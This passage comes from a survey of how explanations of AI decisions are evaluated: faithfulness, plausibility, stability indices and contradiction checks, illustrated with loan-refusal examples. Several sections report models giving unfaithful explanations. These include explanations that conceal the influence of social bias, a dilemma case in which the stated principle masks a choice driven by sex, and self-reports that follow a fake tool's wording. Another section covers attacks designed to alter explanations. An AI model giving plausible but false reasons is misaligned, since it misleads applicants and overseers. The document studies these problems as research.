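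Researchers have found similar behaviour in real models. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used one language model to change details in questions put to another, to see which details affected the answers. Matton then compared these with the details mentioned in the explanations and found that some explanations hid the influence of social bias.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a case that works like the postcode test. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

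When models in that study predicted people's incomes from census data, however, their explanations were misleading more often when the researchers had changed a person's education or occupation. Changing sex, race or age made little difference, so hidden social bias was not the usual problem. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, which is less sinister than hiding the real reason but just as hard to notice in a letter.

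### Turning plausibility into a score

The oldest kind of score compares the words picked out in a model's explanation with words that people have marked. Suppose a loan officer marks four words in an application as grounds for refusal, and the explanation includes five words, three of which the officer also marked. Precision, the share of the explanation's words that the officer marked, is 3/5. Recall, the share of the officer's words that are in the explanation, is 3/4. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number, here 0.67. Intersection over union divides the three shared words by the six words in either set, which gives 0.5. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists all of these among the usual measures.

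Researchers can compare a full-sentence explanation with one written by an expert. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o compared each explanation with a reference explanation and scored it on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that comparing explanations to a single reference ignores reasonable disagreement. One loan officer might explain a refusal by the applicant's debt and another by their income, when both have the ratio of debt to income in mind. A model that gave the second officer's reason would score lower if the first officer had written the reference. They also object that researchers often ignore who rates the explanations. A letter full of credit jargon might impress an applicant but seem like nonsense to a loan officer, so a plausibility score means little unless we know what kind of reader gave it.

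A rubric avoids the need for a reference, but all these methods have a limit that *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls "the pitfall of plausibility". They compare an explanation with people's existing beliefs, which don't depend on the model. An edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture, can produce a plausible "explanation" of an image classifier without using the classifier.

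Asking better-qualified people does not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

### The rubric in *Rubrik's Cube*

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, wrote a rubric for explanations based on the ones that teachers use to mark essays. It has three types of explanation, and each type adds something to the one above it in this table (the loan examples are illustrations):

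| Type | What it must contain | Qualities to check | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A decision and a reason | Language: grammar, word choice, cohesion. Content: conciseness, appropriateness, coherence | "We refused the loan because your debt is too high." |
| Justification | Evidence as well | Content: plausibility of the evidence | "You owe $40,000 and earn $28,000." |
| Argument | Emotive language or qualifiers as well | Content: clarity of the writer's stance | "You are clearly in no position to borrow more." |

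The evaluator works down the table with yes-or-no questions. If a required part is missing, the explanation belongs to the type above, or to no type if it lacks a decision or a reason. If it fails on a quality, the evaluator labels it a bad example of its type. In either case, marking stops there.

Plausibility is one of the rubric's eight qualities, and it applies only to the evidence. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues adapted the definition from Agarwal and colleagues, and they say the rubric is not meant to test whether explanations are true. They left out fidelity and similar qualities because these concern the inner workings of AI models, and they wanted a rubric for any task. A well-written letter from the bank that cites income could therefore pass every question, even though the bank relies on postcode.

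They used the rubric on a collection of 26,000 explanations that seven people and six language models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions covered common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Two expert evaluators and GPT-4o each rated the same 920 explanations. Most were justifications, and few were bad.

When a language model wrote a bad commentary, the fault was almost always a lack of conciseness: about 97% of cases for models with downloadable weights and 99% for the others. Typically the model repeated details from the question. Among the human writers, the general annotators struggled with coherence and the language-assessment professionals with grammar.

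These percentages do not show that the models' evidence was plausible. Marking stops at the first failure, so an evaluator who rejects a commentary as too wordy never reaches the question about evidence. A bank that scored its letters this way might learn mainly that they were too long, and little about whether their evidence was plausible.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also found that on the questions about logical fallacies, language models tended to write arguments, the most persuasive of the three types of explanation, when their answers were wrong. They did not find this pattern in the other three tasks. They suspect that it has to do with the fallacy task, since more than one fallacy can fit the same example.

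### Reports that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models' reports about their own state depend on the facts or on the wording of the context. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error message, so the task was impossible. With each action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats these ratings purely as output, without assuming that the models feel anything.

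There were 80 main runs. In half of them, the models could also call a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" and reset their internal state. In reality, the tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, the models had a plain status check instead. Szeider compared the rating a model gave when it called the tool with its rating at the next action:

| Model | Change after the reset tool | Change after the status check |
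|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Across all four models, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models called the reset tool, although the task was still impossible. GPT-5.1's rating had the least room to fall because it already averaged about 2 when the model called the tool. For that model, the difference between the two tools could be due to chance.

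Szeider then did 120 more runs to find the cause. The tool's description was enough by itself to lower ratings, which still fell by 1.29 points on average when Szeider kept the description but made the returned message neutral. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress did not stop the drop in Gemini or Grok. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool when given that instruction.

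The ratings are plausible, since a reset ought to bring relief, but they are poor evidence of how the task is going. They may still be faithful, however. Szeider compares them to a patient's report after taking a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be reporting accurately, because the expectation of relief has reduced the pain. Similarly, the description may have changed something inside the model, which the rating then reflected. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a model that simply wrote what fitted the story.

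The models also chose when to call each tool. If they called one when their ratings were at a peak, the ratings might have fallen anyway. But the models also chose when to run the status check, which led to smaller drops, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

These were reports about a state, not reasons for a prediction, and a model could be bad at one and good at the other. To find out, a lender could adapt the method by adding a line to the prompt that falsely says a fairness check is complete, then seeing whether the stated reasons change while the decisions stay the same.

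### How much self-explanations reveal

The best recent evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that they helped other models predict a model's behaviour. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly short profiles of people, and the cases in each pair differed in one or two details. Five predictor models saw a model's answer for one case and had to predict its answer for the other.

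The study's main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in guessing accuracy that an explanation provides. If the guesses are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has added 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Perfect scores were impossible because the models sometimes changed their answers between runs. But for the two models that the researchers checked, an ideal guesser could have reached 78% and 91%, while the actual scores were about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

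The researchers then replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first model's workings, so it could only offer a plausible reason. Its explanations were nearly as helpful. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations do seem to contain some information that another model can't provide, but the other model's explanations still gave about nine tenths of the benefit.

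That supports plausibility, at least in ordinary cases. If a model mostly uses sensible reasons, a sensible-sounding explanation will usually be roughly right. But there are exceptions, such as a bank that relies on postcodes, and between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five guessing models at once.

Plausibility and faithfulness can also improve together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that with each doubling of model size, a model's suggested edits to the input actually changed its answer 12 percentage points more often, and that larger models' explanations were closer to human ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility scores and a measure of faithfulness, but it tested too few models for the result to be certain.

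Agarwal and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that training on human ratings rewards answers that seem coherent to the rater, and so favours plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness, but they did not measure this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined successive versions of one model, Olmo 3, from the later stages of its training and found signs that its explanations became more faithful. This suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable, though one model is not enough to settle the question.

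### Should a robustness index reward plausibility?

The case for putting plausibility back into an index like the SRI has four premises:

1. A bank runs the index to find out when people should stop relying on a model's explanations.
2. People can rely on an explanation only if it makes sense to them.
3. Measures of change cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense.
4. A plausibility score can.

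*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) supports the second premise. It treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation, and understanding as a prerequisite for using it. The earlier example of a model that relied on phone numbers shows that the third premise is right. The fourth premise depends on whether the judge's scores are reliable.

Even if all four premises hold, the argument is only about explanations, and the bank also wants to know about its model. A drop in plausibility is a warning about the model only if the explanation is faithful. If the attributions are sound and postcode is at the top of the list, the bank can infer from a low score that its model is doing something odd. The score of an explanation that a language model made up reflects only the quality of the writing.

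The main objection to including plausibility in the index is that it rewards false explanations that sound reasonable. Suppose the index averages plausibility with two stability scores, both 0.90. A letter that truthfully cites the postcode might score 0.20 for plausibility, for an index of 0.67. A letter that falsely cites income might score 0.90, for an index of 0.90. Under Baviskar's alarm levels, only the truthful letter would lead to enhanced monitoring.

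The low score is in one sense a correct warning, because the bank ought to investigate a model that relies on postcodes. But the bank can raise the score by fixing the model or by changing the letter, and changing the letter is easier. A developer who tunes the letter-writing system to raise its scores could also get the same result by accident, much as in the film-review example.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this to conflicting aims. People ask for an explanation to understand a decision, but pursuing plausibility serves to justify it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is "an ethical issue".

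Defenders of plausibility can reply that a faithful explanation is no use to someone who can't follow it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model for the value of 5 factorial (5!). A faithful answer would describe what happens inside the model, which may be nothing like human arithmetic. The student is better off with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. But Agarwal and colleagues list finance, along with medicine and law, among the fields where faithfulness is essential, so they don't extend this argument to lending.

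The reply also treats clarity and plausibility as the same quality. Readers need explanations they can understand, but "we refused your loan because of your postcode" is easy to understand. It is implausible because the reason seems a bad one, and the applicant needs to know that. An index could reward clear writing without rewarding reasons for sounding acceptable. Jacovi and Goldberg favour something similar, in which people see the steps the model took and decide whether those steps are reasonable.

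Herrewijnen and colleagues want to shift the debate to actionability, by which they mean whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They think faithfulness still matters, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". An applicant who wrongly believes that income was the problem might spend a year getting a better-paid job, apply again from the same address, and be refused again.

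Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest three uses for language models: giving people arguments to weigh before they make a decision, offering a range of views for discussion, and putting the results of more faithful methods into plain words. For the last use, they want restricted prompts, a fixed output format and a step that checks the text. Their opinion paper reports no test of these ideas. The check matters because a model can leave out information, as happened with the loan amount in Pratama and Tseng's generated text.

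By the same reasoning, an index should probably score plausibility only for explanations that first pass a faithfulness check, either against the attributions or by changing the inputs. A low score would then mean that the model probably relies on a reason that an expert finds strange, and the bank could not raise the score by rewriting the letter.

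## Stability: whether an explanation stays the same when it should

All three terms of the SRI formula measure stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input, the wording or the run changes in a way that should not matter. If an applicant's income rises by $10 and the bank's reason for refusing the loan switches from debt to length of employment, most people would suspect something is wrong with the explanation. But someone has to decide which changes should not matter, so a stability score depends on what the researcher changes, what has to stay fixed for a fair comparison, and how they measure the difference between two explanations.

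### What to change and what to keep fixed

Researchers have changed at least four things:

| What changes | Loan example | A possible reason for a different explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The applicant's income rises by $10 | The model or the explanation method is very sensitive at that point |
| Wording | The application says "salary" instead of "income" | A language model reacts to the word and not just its meaning |
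| Run | The bank explains the same application twice | The explanation method involves chance |
| Model version | The bank retrains its model | The new model reaches similar predictions by another route |

A good score for stability under one kind of change is weak evidence of stability under others. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared equivalent models from separate training runs by correlating each model's explanation with the average of the others. On a simple task, the explanations agreed almost perfectly, but this agreement doesn't show how a typing error in the input would affect them.

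The size of the change is also hard to standardise. Adding 1 to an applicant's number of missed payments is a much bigger change than adding $1 to their income. The same problem affects tests that alter a language model's written reasoning. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that altering the same number of steps may be a strong change in one task and a weak one in another.

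Most researchers require the prediction to stay the same because that is easy to check. But a model can reach the same prediction for a different reason, so this condition is not quite right.

### When an explanation ought to change

Suppose the bank's model bases its prediction on debt if an applicant's income is below $30,000, and otherwise on time in the current job. An applicant with heavy debts earns $29,990 and started a new job three months ago. The model predicts a 60% chance of default because of the debt. If the applicant earned $20 more, the model would still predict 60%, but the reason would be the short time in the job.

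An accurate explanation has to switch from debt to employment, which would lower its stability score. If the bank cited debt both times, its explanation would be perfectly stable but false the second time.

So both the model's prediction and its real reason should stay fixed. A bank can't check the reason directly, because it needs the explanation to find out what the reason is. Researchers can partly get around this by building small models whose reasons they know by design, or by changing one input at a time, as in the earlier postcode test.

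Without such a check, a low score could have two causes. The explanation method may be erratic, in which case the bank needs a better method. Or the reason for the model's decision may have changed and the explanation may have correctly reflected this, in which case the bank should look at the model. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) compared explanations across several years of field trials and acknowledges that its results "do not identify why the underlying explanations differ across years".

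The SRI is especially exposed to this ambiguity, because Baviskar's attack will often move the prediction as well.

### Two swaps that score alike

The choice of measure matters just as much. Take two refused applicants and compute their attributions before and after a small change to the input. (These attributions are in log-odds, a scale on which many credit models add up evidence, so they don't have to sum to a probability.)

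| | Debt | Income | Loan amount | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| First applicant, after | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second applicant, before | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Second applicant, after | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

For the first applicant, loan amount and years in job have swapped ranks, but neither had much effect on the prediction. Debt is still by far the main reason. For the second applicant, the main reason for the refusal has changed from debt to income.

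The standard measures don't distinguish these cases. Cosine similarity is slightly higher for the second applicant (0.998), whose main reason changed, than for the first (0.997). Rank correlation is 0.8 for both, because a swap at the bottom of the list lowers it as much as a swap at the top.

This is the argument for using a judge that compares meaning. A language model given "mainly because of your debt" and then "mainly because of your income" should detect that the bank's main reason has changed. Under the SRI formula, it would have to score the second applicant's pair below about 0.45 for the index to fall below Baviskar's first alarm level of 0.75.

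The case is weaker than it looks. Debt and income were almost tied both times, so a letter that named both would hardly have changed. The judge may treat the change as a reversal or a trivial adjustment, depending on how the software describes a gap of 0.02.

Nor does it take a language model to detect that the top reason has changed. A program can simply compare the first item in each list. A subtler option is rank-biased overlap, which compares the top item of the two lists, then the top two, then the top three and so on, with less weight at each step. If the weight halves each time, the first applicant's lists score 0.90 and the second's 0.44. (Two identical lists of four would score 0.94, because the formula leaves some weight for items further down.)

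A judge would still have the advantage when two differently named reasons amount to much the same thing.

### Giving credit for synonyms

*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) addresses the problem of similar words without using a judge. The models being explained classify texts, and each explanation lists the words that mattered most. An attacker replaces words in the text with synonyms, trying to change the explanation without changing the model's output.

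In one example, the attacker edits a patient's description of a rash, changing "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". The explanations before and after the edit each list seven words and share four. The Jaccard index (intersection over union) divides those four by the ten different words in the two lists, which gives 0.40. By that measure, the explanation has lost more than half its content, although a doctor would see almost no difference.

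Burger gives partial credit for each replaced word:

$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{Syn}(a,M(a))}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the two lists, M(a) is the word in B that corresponds to a, and Syn is a similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical words. Burger mainly computed Syn from word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. In the rash example, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

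The score depends on how replaced words are counted in the denominator. If three words have all been replaced, by words with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the formula gives 1.8/6, or 0.30. Burger suggests it may be fairer to count each matched pair once, which gives 1.8/3, or 0.60. A reader who doesn't know which version a study used could misread its scores by a factor of two.

Burger then rescored attacks that had succeeded on the ordinary measures, meaning that they had pushed the similarity below a threshold of between 30% and 60%. The data were short tweets and longer descriptions of symptoms:

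| Average success rate of attacks | Tweets: ordinary | Tweets: weighted | Symptoms: ordinary | Symptoms: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total shift in rank) | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| Kendall's tau distance | 98% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, weight falling by half | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |

On the first two measures, nearly all the apparent fragility came from treating synonyms as unrelated words. When a thesaurus replaced the embeddings, the Jaccard success rates fell less, to 34% and 28%. Burger concludes that earlier studies may have overstated how unstable explanations are.

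They may have, but these figures probably exaggerate the effect. The attacks searched for low scores on the ordinary measures, and Burger applied the weighting only afterwards because repeating the search would have taken over a month of computing. Burger says this understates the conclusions. But an attacker who targeted the weighted measure would choose different words and probably succeed more often.

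The method would also be awkward to use on a bank's letters. It requires matching each new word to the old one, which is possible only because the attacks replace one word at a time. Two freely written letters can't be matched this way. Embeddings also tend to give opposites such as "high" and "low" a fairly high similarity, because people use them in similar contexts. Synonym weighting wouldn't help with the two refused applicants above, because the four feature names are the same before and after, so the Jaccard index is 1 for both.

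Embedding the whole explanation removes the need for pairing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) turns each explanation into one list of numbers and measures the cosine similarity between lists. This method needs little compute and gives the same answer every time, which a language-model judge may not, but explanations with opposite meanings can still score as similar.

### The Explanation Reliability Index and the constant explainer

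In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a more general way to score stability, the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI):

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},\qquad \Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(E(x),E(\tau(x))\big)\big]$$

E(x) is the explanation for input x, τ is a small random change, and d is a distance between explanations. The drift, Δ, is the average distance. A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 3 gives 0.25. The changes are meant to be ordinary ones, not the worst ones an attacker could choose, as in Baviskar's attack.

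Sengupta and colleagues based the index on four axioms, or requirements for a reliable explanation:

- **Small changes to the input** should cause only small changes in the explanation.
- **Redundant features** should not distort it. If a model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, merging the two should leave the explanation consistent.
- **Small updates to the model** should bring the index close to 1 as the change in the explanation shrinks.
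- **Slight shifts in the population** of inputs should move the average explanation only slightly.

Each requirement has its own version of the index, and another version, ERI-T, compares explanations at successive points in time.

The paper's most useful result is that a constant explainer, which gives the same explanation whatever the input, gets a perfect index of 1 because its drift is zero. Sengupta and colleagues compared it with gradient × input, a real method that multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the model's output for that feature. They measured usefulness by R², which here measures how well a simple model can predict the outcome from the features that the explainer ranks highest (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

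| Explainer | Drift over time | ERI-T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.874 | 0.205 | 0.869 |
| Based on the label only | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Average attribution | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In this table, the more stable explainers are less useful. A bank that told every refused applicant that the problem was their debt would also be giving stable explanations of little use. Fixed explanations like this would do well on the SRI too. If the bank replaced its SHAP values with one fixed list, the cosine and the rank correlation would both be 1, and a competent judge would rate the two identical sentences as fully consistent.

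Sengupta and colleagues accept that stability alone does not make an explanation good, and they recommend pairing the index with a test of usefulness. They still call stability necessary, but their table makes that doubtful because the most useful explainer scores lowest on the index. If the real drivers of a prediction change from one hour to the next, a good explanation should have high drift over time.

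The index can also depend on the units of the attributions. With ordinary straight-line distance, the formula gives 0.95 for the refused applicant above whose main reason stayed the same and 0.97 for the one whose main reason changed. If the bank multiplies every attribution by 100 to avoid decimals, the same explanations score 0.17 and 0.26. Cosine distance avoids this problem. Sengupta and colleagues report that explainers ranked in roughly the same order when they changed the distance measure, but that wouldn't help a bank that had set an alarm at a fixed index value.

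The paper's main results should also be read with some caution. One drift value for SHAP is −0.2885, but an average of distances cannot be negative. An explainer that gives random numbers has a drift over time of at most 0.0061 on all three datasets, which would make it almost perfectly stable. The best method in the comparison is the research group's own, and its drift is zero everywhere by construction, according to a note. The point about the constant explainer still holds because it follows from the formula alone.

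### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much explanations, or their scores, differ when the same input is run again. Evaluators need to know it before they can say that a change to the input altered an explanation.

Some explanation methods involve no chance, and DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its catalogue of metrics that repeated runs are worth comparing only for methods that do. Many popular methods are partly random. LIME draws random samples around each case, most SHAP software samples subsets of features, and a language model usually picks each word partly at random.

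*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) recomputes an explanation several times on the same input with different random seeds, then averages its similarity to the original, using cosine similarity and Spearman correlation. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains language models' readings of financial text, ranks the features in each run and measures how far each feature's rank is, on average, from its rank in the averaged explanation. A feature whose rank changes by three places between identical runs is a poor choice for the main reason in a letter.

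A better prompt may not reduce the variation between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which studied this variation in language models' reasoning, found that fixes to the prompt and to the program that reads the answers corrected systematic errors but did not reduce the variation.

The floor matters because two explanations of the same input can already differ. Suppose a bank's letter-writing system produces two letters about the same application, and their similarity is 0.55. If the bank then changes the applicant's income slightly and the similarity is 0.53, the change has had almost no effect. If the first two letters had scored 0.95, a score of 0.53 would be a large drop.

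### RobustExplain: scores near 0.5

The missing floor makes the results of *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) hard to interpret. Four language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, explained why an online shop had recommended a product. The shop, its 200 products and its 100 customers were all synthetic.

They then altered the customers' histories in five ways: adding random purchases or clicks, shuffling the order of events, adding items from categories the customer rarely used, replacing some items to imitate a change in taste, and deleting details such as ratings and dates. They applied each change at five levels of severity to 20 customers' histories, which produced 500 pairs of explanations per model.

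The score for each pair combines four measures: similarity of wording, shared keywords, BLEU and similarity of length. Averaged over the five kinds of tampering, it hardly moved as the tampering became more severe:

| Severity | 1 (mildest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (severest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.533 | 0.532 | 0.523 | 0.517 | 0.524 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret scores around 0.5 as moderate robustness, and the small decline as a sign that the models pick up customers' general preferences. But that doesn't explain why the score is already down to 0.533 at the mildest level of tampering, which may add only one item to a history of 10 to 50.

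Most of the gap between 0.533 and 1 may be noise, because the models may word their explanations differently every time. Zhang and colleagues report no second run on an unchanged history, and they don't give the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They write that comparing pairs isolates the effect of the tampering, but pairing doesn't remove randomness between runs. If two explanations of the same unchanged history also scored about 0.53, the mildest tampering would have had no measurable effect. Running each model a second time on the unchanged histories of twenty customers would have settled the question.

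The wording measure adds to the problem because what Zhang and colleagues call semantic similarity is a bag-of-words cosine, which compares how often each word occurs in the two texts and ignores word order and meaning. It has the same weakness as BLEU. "Your debt raised your risk" and "your debt lowered your risk" score 0.86, while a model that gave the same explanation in different words each time would look unstable.

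The paper gives no numerical weights for the four measures, only a partial order in which wording similarity has the highest weight and keywords the second highest. No set of weights is consistent with all the published figures. The largest model outscores the smallest by 0.059 on wording, 0.054 on keywords, and 0.047 on both BLEU and length. Any weighted average of the four must therefore show a gap of at least 0.047, but the published gap in the overall score is 0.040.

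The overall average of 0.509 in the results by model is also inconsistent with the averages by severity, which are all higher. According to one passage, missing details are the kind of tampering that models handle best, but in the tables the average is highest for changes in taste (0.512) and lowest for shuffling (0.506). These differences are tiny, and without a noise floor it isn't clear that they mean anything.

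Some of the instability is also correct behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who had mostly looked at electronics gets a smartphone recommendation. After Zhang and colleagues add random books and household goods to the history, the explanation mentions browsing "across electronics and various product categories", which accurately describes the new history. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations should respond when preferences really change, and that telling such changes from noise remains an open problem.

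### Does the top reason survive a typing error?

A larger study avoids much of the noise problem by using an explanation method that doesn't generate text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, removed each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. The word whose removal lowers confidence most counts as the main reason for the answer. They ran the models at temperature zero, so that the models always chose the most likely word, and altered the texts with typing errors, deletions, reordering, synonyms and machine translation into German and back.

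Their measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the top word changes. It would have distinguished the two refused applicants above, since only the second one's main reason changed. Over 64,800 cases, the flip rate averaged 0.470 for two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa, older models that read a text and return a label) and 0.125, or 73% lower, for four decoders (models that generate text).

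The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The encoders' flip rates were then 0.471 and 0.465, and the decoders' ranged from 0.075 to 0.133. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and design on the gap, because the smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder.

Some flips were unavoidable because the researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the words at random, which would have removed the top word itself in up to about 12% of word-deletion cases. This alone could account for more than half of the decoders' flip rate of 0.198 for word deletion. The encoders' rate was 0.834, which is too high for deletion of the top word to explain. Synonyms and translation made little difference to either group, with flip rates of 0.030 or less.

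RoBERTa kept the same label in 100% of cases on all three datasets, which is suspicious because the disturbances included deleting a fifth of the words. A model that gave every input the same label would also score 100%, and its choice of top word would mean very little. If something like this happened, the comparison exaggerates how unstable a properly working encoder is.

Stability could also depend on the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues checked their method against LIME only for BERT on one dataset, where LIME was even less stable, so their check doesn't show that decoders would keep their lead under another method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair*. They tested three chest X-ray models, all with an AUROC above 0.99, using two methods that highlight the image regions behind a prediction. Under one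 method, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations, with an overlap of 0.777. Under the other, its score fell by 17.3% and a different model came first. Similarly, Baviskar's stress value of 0.68 comes from a credit model explained with SHAP, and another attribution method might rank calm and stress differently.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the largest decoders for audits and compliance, at an estimated 636 times the cost of the encoders. They also warn that a model can be "stably misleading", so a bank that paid for the most stable explanations would still need to check that they were true.

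### Similarity between different cases with the same label

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines stability differently. Its Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of all pairs of inputs with the same label. For film reviews, it compares the explanation for one positive review with the explanation for another.

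The scores were very low, from about 0.005 to 0.22 across three models and two sets of reviews. Sakib and colleagues treat low values as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. But a good model should pick up different words in each review, because one reviewer may like a film for its acting and another for its jokes. Similarly, a bank may refuse one applicant for having too much debt and another for having too little income. If the explanations for all its refusals had a similarity close to 1, that would suggest the model considered only one thing or the bank was using a constant explainer.

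Sakib and colleagues also replaced about a fifth of the words in the reviews with synonyms. The score for BERT on one test set fell from 0.110 to 0.095, which they take as evidence that its explanations are sensitive to small changes. But they compared the reworded reviews with one another, not with the originals. Every explanation could have changed completely without affecting the score, as long as the new explanations resembled each other as much as the old ones did. To measure stability in the usual sense, they would have to compare each review's explanation with the explanation for its reworded version.

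## Internal consistency: whether an explanation contradicts itself or the prediction

Baviskar's first description of the SRI also has the judge score internal consistency, but never defines it. Researchers use "consistency" for at least four properties. Take the refused loan again, where debt raised the predicted risk most, income came second and years in job lowered it slightly. Each letter below lacks one of the four properties and has the other three:

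| Property | Letter | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No self-contradiction | "We refused your application mainly because of your debt. You may reapply at any time. We accept new applications only after six months." | The last two sentences can't both be true |
| Agreement with the prediction | "We refused your application. Your years in your job lowered your estimated risk." | The only reason given is a reason to approve |
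| Agreement across related cases | "We refused your application mainly because of your debt. We never lend to people who owe more than half their income." | The bank has just lent to someone who does |
| Agreement with the attributions | "We refused your application mainly because of your income. Your debt also raised your estimated risk." | Debt mattered more than income |

An explanation is internally consistent, in the strict sense, if it doesn't contradict itself or the prediction. Anyone with the letter and the decision can check this. Checking agreement across related cases also requires the bank's other decisions, and checking agreement with the attributions requires the list of attributions. The SRI's judge compares explanations from before and after an attack, so its score is closest to a measure of agreement across related cases.

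The properties overlap. If a letter says that debt raised the risk and then that debt lowered it, one of the two sentences must also disagree with the attributions. The first letter in the table contradicts itself about reapplying instead, because the attributions don't cover that.

### Finding contradictions in a text

A natural language inference (NLI) model can check for contradictions with little compute. People label pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither, and the model learns to predict the label. Another way, which takes more compute, is to ask a language-model judge whether the two sentences can both be true.

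Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, compared the two methods on synthetic legal documents about a fictional aerospace company, into which they had planted contradictions. They also tried a combination of the two, which in effect sides with whichever method is more confident when they disagree. The published percentages imply these counts for 100 pairs of sentences from the same document, 38 of which human annotators had labelled as contradictions:

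| Method | Pairs flagged | Real contradictions | False alarms | Contradictions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 83 | 31 | 52 | 7 |
| Judge (GPT-4o) | 39 | 29 | 10 | 9 |
| Combination | 38 | 34 | 4 | 4 |

All three did worse when the sentences came from different documents. Only 16% of the NLI model's alarms were correct, compared with 32% of the judge's and 66% of the combination's. This matters to a bank that wants to compare its letters.

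The combination made some surprising mistakes. It missed the contradiction between a sentence requiring all joint projects after 10 April to follow a framework and another exempting them from it. It also wrongly flagged two compatible rules as contradictory, one about approving summaries before submission and the other about distributing them afterwards.

People aren't reliable at finding contradictions either. Reviewers who read whole documents noticed the planted contradiction only 43% of the time, but annotators who saw the two sentences side by side agreed with each other 96% of the time. Contradictions in long texts seem hard to find but easy to confirm, so a machine that flags suspicious pairs for a person to check could be useful even if it makes mistakes.

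### Comparing sentences with attributions

Checking a letter against the attributions needs less judgment from the language model. In *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), the model reads the text and records each feature's importance rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. An ordinary program then compares this record with the SHAP table.

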